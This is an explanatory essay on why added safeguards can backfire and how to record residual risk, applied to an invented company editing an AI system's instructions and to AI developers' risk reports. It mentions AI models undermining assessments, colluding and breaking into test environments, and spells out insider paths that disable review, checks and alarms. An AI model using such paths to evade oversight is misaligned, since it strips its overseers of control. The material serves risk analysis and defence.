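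A backup can also do damage by accident. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from an earlier book by Sagan. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying over its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the base stopped reporting, the crew could say whether it still existed, which would help commanders avoid mistaking lost contact for a Soviet attack. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, it might have led commanders to make that mistake.

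### Leaving it to somebody else

People, unlike engines, can become less careful when they have a backup. Sagan calls this social shirking. In one of the cases discussed at Stanford, two FBI-led task forces knew that an army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, had emailed a leading al-Qaeda figure. Each thought the other was following his later messages, but neither was. Sixteen more messages went unread before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009.

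Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects the same problem at NASA. More than 100 people reviewed the Genesis spacecraft without noticing the upside-down switches that apparently caused it to crash. He thinks fewer reviewers might have done better, but that is a guess, because 100 careful people can also miss the same fault if they all rely on the same drawings.

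Adding a reviewer can make a system less safe if it leads reviewers to shirk. Suppose one attentive reviewer at the invented company catches 60% of harmful changes. The company adds a second, and either of them can reject a change. Each assumes that the other is reading closely, makes less effort and catches only 30%. Even if their misses are independent, 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of harmful changes get past both reviewers. The company now pays two reviewers who together catch 51%, compared with the 60% that one attentive reviewer caught alone.

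Two reviewers match the original one if each catches a share x of harmful changes such that (1 − x)² = 0.4, or about 37%. Three reviewers would each have to catch 26%. If one harmful change in five is too subtle for anyone to catch, the threshold for two reviewers rises to 40% of all harmful changes.

So the second reviewer does harm only if both lose nearly two-fifths of their effectiveness. Experiments on group effort have found smaller losses. In 1979 the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could. People made 82% as much noise when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they believed five others were. If reviewers' detection rates also fell by 18%, from 60% to 49%, the pair would catch 74% of harmful changes. But a reviewer can approve a change without reading it, so the loss could be larger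 than in a shouting experiment. In a later study, the three psychologists found that people stopped slacking when they thought the experimenters could measure each person's noise.

### Taking more risk

People can also respond to a safeguard by behaving more dangerously, which Sagan calls overcompensation. He cites research that found more child poisonings after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 2002 that the caps had cut children's deaths from aspirin by about a third. Some parents may have become careless even though the caps saved lives overall.

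Sagan explains the Challenger launch in the same way. He objects that Vaughan's account of gradual acceptance doesn't explain why nobody insisted on waiting until the afternoon, when the weather was expected to improve. He thinks the launch went ahead because managers trusted the backup O-ring. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. Another official later said that "we had faith in the secondary", but the cold had stiffened both O-rings.

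The two explanations are compatible, since years of minor damage could make a leak look normal while the backup seal made it look survivable. The evidence for Sagan's explanation comes from what people said after the accident, and it can't show that they would have postponed the launch if the joint had only one seal.

The invented company could overcompensate for its automated check by attempting more risky changes. If the product team believes the check catches 90% of harmful changes, it might attempt ten times as many risky ones and expect no extra harm. If the check actually catches only half, five times as much harm gets through as before the company had a check. The company may reasonably trade some of the added safety for useful features, but it can only do so sensibly if it knows what the check catches.

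### How many guards are too many?

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that it is wrong to assume that guards don't affect each other. He also added to Sagan's list, noting that a site that expands quickly may overwork its existing guards, rush background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants.

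But Bunn argued that these effects don't settle whether to hire more guards, because other effects favor a larger force. Some guards said that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might make each of them more willing to fight. More guards also make a two-person rule possible. And although a larger force is more likely to contain a traitor, it is better able to cope with one. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the remaining four guards face four opponents, whereas in a force of 20, 19 guards would face those four.

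The two also used different figures for shirking. Sagan assumed that one guard working alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead considered reductions of 15% or 5% of its current level. In another version, a lone guard is 10% effective, but each new colleague raises everyone's effectiveness by a fifth until there are ten guards. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

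| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points (Sagan) | Each addition costs 15% (Bunn) | Each addition costs 5% (Bunn) | Each addition helps the others (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

A second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's, but the columns differ on the effect of adding more. Bunn finds a percentage loss more plausible, since many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently don't think the sixth guard makes everyone useless. He acknowledges that nobody has published data on the real curve. He also doubts that a single percentage is the right measure, because a force that can beat three attackers may lose to ten.

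Bunn proposed testing how well forces of different sizes perform by staging mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment like that used in laser tag. He warned that guards who know they are in a test have less reason to shirk. The tests also have to be run honestly. For years, the contractor guarding Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. Bunn and Sagan report that the contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance.

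The two agreed on most of this by the time they wrote the guide together. The guide tells managers not to assume that more guards bring more security, but also not to rely on any single measure, because several real layers can make an insider's task very difficult.

### Simulating the guards

Navid Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) turned Sagan's argument into a computer model. Managers in the model hire guards whenever security seems too low, but they notice changes late and hiring takes time. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's mechanisms separately and together.

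The results supported two of the three. When infiltrators joined a growing guard force, security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made the problem worse until the money ran out. Shirking alone wasted guards without causing a collapse, but it made the fall in security worse when infiltrators were also present. Overcompensation alone did not make security collapse either, but in longer runs managers kept opening risky facilities whenever security looked good, which left the site vulnerable to infiltrators.

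Ghaffarzadegan had no data, so these results depend heavily on values he assumed. In the equations in the conference version of the paper, a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so enough hiring can always make up for shirking. On his figures, 12 guards do the work of about eight attentive ones, and 18 do the work of ten. If effectiveness could fall to zero, as in Sagan's example, shirking alone could make the whole force ineffective. He also assumes that guards are 20 times as likely to be infiltrators once the force is 20% too large for its supervisors.

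A simulation like this can show that Sagan's argument is coherent and which assumptions it depends on, but not how often real guards shirk or change sides. Ghaffarzadegan recommends expanding supervision along with the guard force, which brought security to its target in the model. This is sensible advice, but the model was almost bound to support it because he had assumed that good supervision keeps infiltrators out.

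### When the safeguard causes the accident

Sagan's article builds on normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called these accidents normal because he thought such systems would inevitably have them, even if rarely. A new safeguard is one more part that can fail and affect the rest. The invented company's five layers form ten pairs that might interfere with each other, and a sixth layer would make it 15.

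The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit had an accident of this kind in 1966. A metal plate broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate as a safety measure in case the core melted.

Perrow's theory doesn't specify how many layers are too many, and most pairs of layers never interfere. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have long safety records despite their complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that conclusions from such organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* takes a middle position, accepting that complex systems always contain hidden faults but arguing that built-in safeguards block most paths to an accident.

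At the invented company, most layers are also software, which needs access to other systems to protect them. Suppose the company lets its monitoring program restore the old instructions whenever it detects a problem. The company no longer has to wait for the head of operations, but the program now needs permission to change the live instructions. Whoever controls the program could publish new instructions without passing the review or the automated check. The company can avoid this by letting the program restore only the last approved version.

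An ordinary fault in security software can do a great deal of damage. In July 2024, a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The program had deep access to the operating system so that it could catch attackers, and that access let the fault crash the whole computer.

A safeguard can also make the people who respond to it less alert. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and hammered on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several detectors, but the site had recently installed a system that produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Bunn and Sagan think the guards had grown tired of checking. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed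 it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

### Two engines across an ocean

Redundancy works very well when somebody measures each part and keeps the failures independent. American regulators let a type of twin-engine airliner fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if its engines shut down in flight no more than 0.02 times per 1,000 hours across the world's fleet. At that limit, a plane with one engine would lose it on one ten-hour flight in 5,000. A plane with two would lose one of them on one flight in 2,500. The chance of the other failing during a three-hour diversion would be about six in 100,000, so if the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one flight in 42 million. Modern engines generally shut down less often than the limit allows.

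Airlines have learned not to assume that a plane's engines will fail independently. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped in flight. The crew restarted one and landed safely. Norman recalls that the pilot at first thought all his engines couldn't be failing because the chance was one in a million. American rules for long flights now generally keep one mechanic from doing the same work on both engines of a twin-engine plane during a single maintenance visit.

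### Testing a new layer

Before keeping a new layer, the invented company should find out what that layer catches that the others miss, and how it changes the way they behave. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of harmful changes, and a new check catches a share c of those the reviewer misses. The company is better off only if the reviewer still catches more than (0.6 − c)/(1 − c) of harmful changes after the check is added.

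| Share of the reviewer's misses that the new check catches | The reviewer must still catch more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% |

A weak check is therefore worth adding only if it barely affects the reviewer, but a strong one can make up for a reviewer who becomes much less careful. The formula assumes the check does equally well on the extra changes a relaxed reviewer misses. It may do better, since some of those will be easy to catch.

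The company can measure both effects with planted changes, and it will learn faster by tracking each reviewer's detection rate than by tracking the combined rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a reviewer's rate has dropped from 60% to 30%, it needs about 40 planted changes before it adds the layer and 40 after. To have the same chance of noticing that the combined rate has dropped from 60% to 51%, it needs about 470 before and 470 after. At one planted change a week, the first test would take about a year and a half and the second about 18 years. The company should plant changes more often while it tests the layer, and set a date for removing the layer unless the results justify keeping it.

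## How should a design record the risk that remains?

However well the invented company tests its layers, some harmful changes will still get past them. Somebody has to decide whether the company can accept that, and on what evidence. A one-line record of the decision, such as "Insider threat: low. Mitigated by peer review," would not show whether reviewers caught nine harmful changes in ten or one in ten, or whether the platform administrator could publish without asking them.

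### Ten parts of a useful entry

| Part | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Harm | The event itself, such as "the assistant helps someone make a weapon" |
| Path | How the harm gets past each layer in turn |
| People | Everyone who could cause it, alone or together |
| Evidence | Test results, logs and permission lists, with their dates |
| Likelihood | A range, and where it came from |
| Severity | How bad the harm could be, how long it could last and whether anyone could undo it |
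| Who accepts it | One named person or committee |
| Who bears it | The people the harm would fall on |
| What reopens the decision | Events that would make the entry wrong |
| Expiry date | The day the acceptance ends unless somebody renews it |

The path takes the most work to record because its author has to explain why the harmful change passes each layer. If the author can't explain how it gets past one of them, they have either overestimated the risk or misunderstood that layer. The list of people comes from the search for the smallest group of people who could disable the layers.

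When companies record the remaining risk, they can easily leave out who bears it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question that depends on who carries the risk and who benefits. They note that people tolerate some dangers far more than others, and that Britain's safety regulator published its method for making such decisions after a public inquiry into nuclear safety. The invented company can't hold an inquiry for each entry, but it can at least write down that a weapon would harm strangers while the company earns the revenue.

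### Rules for accepting risk

Makers of medical devices have long had to evaluate residual risk. Under the international standard ISO 14971, a manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, which keeps it from choosing criteria that its test results already meet. It then adds safeguards and compares each remaining risk with the criteria. If a risk is still too high and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer can accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer also has to check whether the safeguards created new hazards, judge all the remaining risks together and tell users about the significant ones.

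American federal agencies rely more on a named individual. Under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, an authorising official decides whether a computer system may operate and takes responsibility for the risk. The approval can carry conditions and an end date. Staff list known weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with the work and resources needed to fix each one and the target dates. The company could use such a plan to remove the administrator's power to silence alarms, but it couldn't set a date for eliminating the chance that two trusted people will collude.

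The EU's AI Act will legally require the evaluation for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9(5) requires safeguards such that the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The requirement was due to start in August 2026 for most of these systems, but an amending law postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The invented company's assistant would probably fall outside Article 9 unless the company offered it for a listed purpose, such as marking exams.

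| | Who accepts the risk | What they compare it with | When they look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer | Criteria set in advance, then medical benefits | When production or use brings new information |
| NIST framework | A named senior official | The agency's tolerance for risk | When the approval ends, or continuously |
| Article 9(5) | The provider, by implication | "Acceptable", which the article does not define | Regularly, throughout the system's life |

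The invented company could take its advance criteria from ISO 14971 and its named official from NIST. None of the three specifically calls for a list of the people who could defeat every safeguard, so the company would have to add that itself.

### Safety cases and the doubts they leave

Whereas an entry describes one risk, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from safety-critical industries and that researchers are now debating how to apply it to the most advanced AI.

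At the invented company, the main claim might be that no change to the instructions will lead the assistant to help with weapons. Smaller claims would support it, for instance that someone reviews every change and that reviewers notice dangerous wording. Evidence such as logs and test results would support these smaller claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby worry that people who write such arguments look for reasons to believe them. They propose recording doubts, which they call defeaters, inside the case. Anyone can attach a defeater to any claim or piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, its writers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. Suppose a colleague objects that the administrator can publish without a review. The company can refute this by removing the power and checking the permissions that the software actually grants. If it leaves the power in place, it must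 record the doubt in the risk record. Refuted doubts also stay on file, so an outside evaluator with the same worry can see how the company answered it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what somebody measured from what the company wants to know. A log can show that a reviewer approved every change, but the safety case needs reviewers to have *read* every change. Inferring that they read what they approved takes another argument, and Anthropic's experiment with testers gives good reason to doubt it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual tests of AI models, such as hiring people to attack them, currently give very low confidence for the same reason. Nobody has a theory that justifies concluding a model is safe in use because the hired attackers failed.

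A case can also miss a danger altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures behind modern aircraft accidents to the early work of deciding what could go wrong and what the system therefore had to do. They say no accident has come from a failure to check that the system met its specification. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after the designers failed to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. For the invented company, a path nobody has thought of may be more dangerous than a wrong number on a recorded path. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "counter-cases", in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe. The outside chemist would be a good choice to make that argument.

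Under one proposed standard, authors should accept an argument only when they can't conceive of new information that would change their minds. A company might meet that standard for a claim that an administrator's account can't alter a certain file, but never for a claim that the administrator is honest, because people's intentions change. Doubts about people will therefore nearly always end up as residual risks.

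### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes the most detailed records of this kind that are relevant to the invented company's problem. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risk. The report covers all of Anthropic, including models that only its staff use. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months, so each one should be replaced within about six months.

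For each of four dangers, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. It then considers how much its models add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does. Its ratings are verbal, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, because continuing keeps it in a position to do beneficial things. That may be right, but Anthropic has a financial interest in this conclusion.

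The February report is weakest on insiders. Its section on sabotage concerns an AI system that causes harm autonomously, and none of its four summaries of the dangers describes an employee who disables a safeguard. It mentions collusion as one way a model might undermine Anthropic's assessment of it, which is a different problem from an author and a reviewer agreeing to pass a bad change.

One of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This covers people or AI systems that make a model misbehave on purpose, for instance by tampering with its training data. The argument for this claim is one of the report's shortest, at less than a page, compared with about 12 pages for the claim that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic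 Risk Report*, a long critical reading, that the short claim alone would keep the overall rating from falling below "low". The chemistry change also does not fit this category well, because the person who made it altered the model's instructions, not the model itself.

The August report includes human review of code changes among the safeguards that can block harm. It covers this review in less than a page and evaluations of automated monitoring in about three. Length is a poor measure of quality, but human reviewers should be scrutinized as closely as software.

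*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic formalised only its misalignment argument. Its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons were looser. The most important finding about insiders came from the weapons section.

### Eleven months without a filter

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. This affected 133 million chats, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of their alerts,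 so one cause disabled a layer that prevents harm and a layer that detects it.

The February report listed these filters among Anthropic's protections, along with manual vetting of users exempt from them. But *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. Clubic reports that outside firms recruited the contractors, and that many of these firms could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant. In a separate incident, contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. An entry listing everyone who could reach a model without filters might have exposed the problem in February.

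Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the unfiltered conversations. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a few could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic raised its rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and concluded that there were now more likely to be other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

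When a company discovers a path missing from its record, it should reconsider the other entries too, because the omission is evidence about its ability to find paths. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

### OpenAI's proposal and the EU's code

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes something closer to a full safety case. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

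The proposal is unusually specific about who accepts the risk. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. They would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives people who want the run to succeed a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down incidents unless honest reporting counts in their favour.

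Under the proposal, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the staff on call in June considered the alert and decided to carry on.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover a change to a released model's instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a wider process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear how many decisions get that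 scrutiny.

Developers who sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They must justify accepting the risk, describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how they made the decision. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the process to released models and to some internal models that might get around oversight.

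The code addresses insiders mainly as people who might steal or leak a model. A developer could follow that part closely and still have an administrator who can publish any instruction without anyone else's approval. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record did not identify who assesses catastrophic risk or who has the authority to pause a model's use.

### What can a company conclude from no failures?

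Many safety records rest on tests or searches that found nothing. The 3/n limit used earlier for joint misses comes from the chance of such a result. If a layer misses each harmful change with probability p, the chance that it stops all n changes in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make a perfect result just 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a layer misses a fraction p of harmful changes, the chance that it stops all n changes planted as a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, and the limit is about 3/n. If the company plants 50 changes and the layer stops them all, the layer could still miss up to about 6% of such changes.

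The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the company cares about. Suppose the company writes 300 test changes by rewording ten ideas 30 times each. If the layer handles every version of an idea the same way, the company has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% rather than 1%.

The search must also be able to find failures. If it finds only a share s of them, the limit rises to about 3/(sn). Anthropic reported three break-ins among roughly 141,000 test runs, then discovered a fourth in transcripts its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

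Finding all four again is reassuring but weak evidence that the search would find others. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic's staff also knew about these four when they designed the search.

The incident rate also depends on what n counts. Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate comes from a wider search that included many tests unrelated to hacking. An entry on hacking tests should therefore use the first rate, corrected for the missing transcripts.

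For events over time, n is the number of years. A company that has seen no insider incidents in two years can rule out only rates above 1.5 a year at the 95% level, and that assumes it would have noticed every incident.

None of this is strong evidence about an adversary, who doesn't choose changes at random. The company could give skilled testers the same access as an employee, ask them to look for a way through, and record how long they searched. A record such as "Two people with editing rights found no path in 20 days" is more informative about a determined insider than a miss rate, although someone else might still find one with more time.

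### Four entries for the invented company

All the numbers in these entries are invented. The company makes 10,000 changes a year to the assistant's instructions and guesses that between 5 and 20 are harmful, mostly by mistake. Staff skip the automated check for a third of all changes. In a test with 50 planted changes, reviewers caught seven, and four got past both the check and the reviewers.

In all four entries, the harm is that the assistant helps someone make a weapon, which in the worst case could kill many people, and members of the public bear the risk.

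| | Administrator acts alone | Administrator and head of operations collude | Check and reviewer both miss | Staff skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Merges without review, disables the check, silences the alarms | The same, and the head of operations refuses to halt the release | The change passes the test requests and the reviewer approves it | Nobody runs the check and the reviewer approves the change |
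| People able to cause it | The administrator | These two together | Any of 30 editors | Any of 30 editors |
| Evidence and its age | Permission list, two days old; nothing on intent | Permission list, two days old; nothing on intent | Planted changes, up to a year old | Log of skipped checks, one day old; the same planted changes |
| Likelihood | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 a year (a guess) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40 a year (a guess) | 0.1 to 2.5 changes a year | 1 to 6 changes a year |
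| How long it could last | Weeks, until users complain | Months | Days, if monitoring works | Days, if monitoring works |
| Who accepts it | Board safety committee, while staff remove the powers | Board safety committee | Head of operations | Head of operations, while staff remove the skip button |
| What reopens it | Any merge without a review | A change in either job | A new model, a new guide or a 25% rise in workload | More than 50 skips in a week |
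| Expires after | 30 days | Six months | Three months | 14 days |

The two right-hand ranges come from the planted changes. Between 3 and 13 harmful changes a year go through the check, and the test suggests that between 3% and 19% of those get past both layers. Between 2 and 7 skip the check, and reviewers alone miss between 74% and 93% of those. If ten changes a year are harmful, about 0.5 get past both layers each year and almost 3 skip the check and get past the reviewers. Recording the risk as "Human error: medium" would not show that most of it comes from skipping the check. Removing the skip button would cut the total from about 3.4 to 0.8 a year, probably a bigger gain than the company could get from training its reviewers.

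The two left-hand ranges are guesses and have to be labeled as such in their entries. The range for the pair assumes that one of them would initiate misconduct as often as the administrator would alone, and that the other would agree 10% to 50% of the time.

The head of operations can't accept the risk in the second column because he could help cause it. The company could apply this rule to every entry, so that nobody approves a risk that depends on their own honesty. If the chief executive can order both people to act, the entry should also name the chief executive, who should not sit on the committee that accepts the risk.

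### False precision and risk matrices

Putting one exact number on a guess makes an entry misleading. If the company wrote that the administrator had a 0.7% chance of abusing the job each year, a reader would assume that somebody had measured it. A range of one in 1,000 to one in 20 shows the committee how little the company knows. It also shows that taking away the administrator's powers would be more useful than trying to judge the administrator's character.

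Words are imprecise, because two readers can agree that a risk is "low" and mean chances that differ a hundredfold. Many organisations combine words in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a colour for each square. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a risk matrix counts a likelihood below 10% as low, a likelihood between 10% and 50% as medium, and harm to between 10 and 100 people as moderate. A 9% chance of injuring 95 people then has low likelihood and moderate harm. An 11% chance of injuring 12 people has medium likelihood and moderate harm, so the matrix ranks it as worse, even though its expected number of injuries is 1.3, compared with 8.6 for the first risk.

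Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can do worse than chance when the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones severe. Safety records often have this pattern, with many small mistakes and a few conceivable disasters. A matrix can still help start a meeting, and it takes much less time than estimating ranges, but the company should not use one to decide which risk to fix first.

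### Who signs, and for how long?

A careful entry is of little use if the person who accepts the risk wants the release to go ahead. The head of product at the invented company would get credit for a successful launch and might have moved to another job before any harm appeared. NIST's framework also has this weakness, since authorising officials usually run the work that the system supports or control that work's budget. One reason for that arrangement is that somebody who gains nothing from the system might refuse even sensible risks. The company could have the head of product set out the case for the benefits in writing and let someone with no stake in the launch decide.

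Entries also become outdated. The company's record may list 50 planted changes, but if they all date from before it replaced its model, they are weak evidence about the current one. Software can trigger some reviews automatically, for example when a person gains administrator rights or when the number of skipped checks exceeds a set limit. A new way for two people to collude won't trigger a review, so each entry also needs an expiry date.

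The expiry date needs a consequence, because an overdue entry is otherwise easy to ignore. For example, the software could disable the button if nobody renews the entry on skipped checks within 14 days. But automatic expiry should never disable a safeguard, and staff must still be able to restore earlier instructions. Renewal can also become a habit, as NASA's waivers did before the Challenger accident. Recording each renewal, and any new evidence for it, makes the habit easier to see.

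### Publishing weaknesses without exposing them

A record like this is useful both to the public and to anyone who wants to cause harm. If the company published the second entry, a criminal would learn which two people to bribe. But without any published record, customers and regulators would have to take the company's word that the layers work.

A common compromise is to publish a summary and give auditors the full record. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic removed text that could increase misuse or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It showed all the removed text to METR and its internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic gave similar reasons for redacting its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. The EU's code lets developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish a shortened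 version where the public needs one. California's SB 53 also allows redactions, but developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

The compromise depends on what the auditors can see and say. METR's staff also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but asked only for minor changes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also have requested an outside review but had not, according to Mowshowitz.

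Anthropic gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, much wider access. Clubic reports that the model read the same section with access to many of Anthropic's internal messages, confidential documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It judged the section honest overall but found one passage more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. According to the iXBT article, it also objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model is a poor judge of a report on the dangers of models like itself, so its approval alone would have been weak evidence. Its criticisms are more useful because they came from comparing the summary with the underlying records, which METR's reviewers did not have.

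Secrecy also protects less against insiders than against strangers. The administrator already knows about the power to silence alarms, so keeping it secret mostly hides it from people who might demand a repair. The company could publish the number of open entries, their ages, who accepts them and roughly how well its reviewers perform. It could withhold the names, the test requests and the family of chemistry that its guide leaves out, and publish details of a weakness after fixing it.

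The full record shows a dishonest employee where the controls are weak. But a reviewer who doesn't know that colleagues skip the automated check can't compensate by reading more carefully. The company could show staff the entries that affect their own work, restrict access to the rest, and keep an access log that the administrator can't edit.
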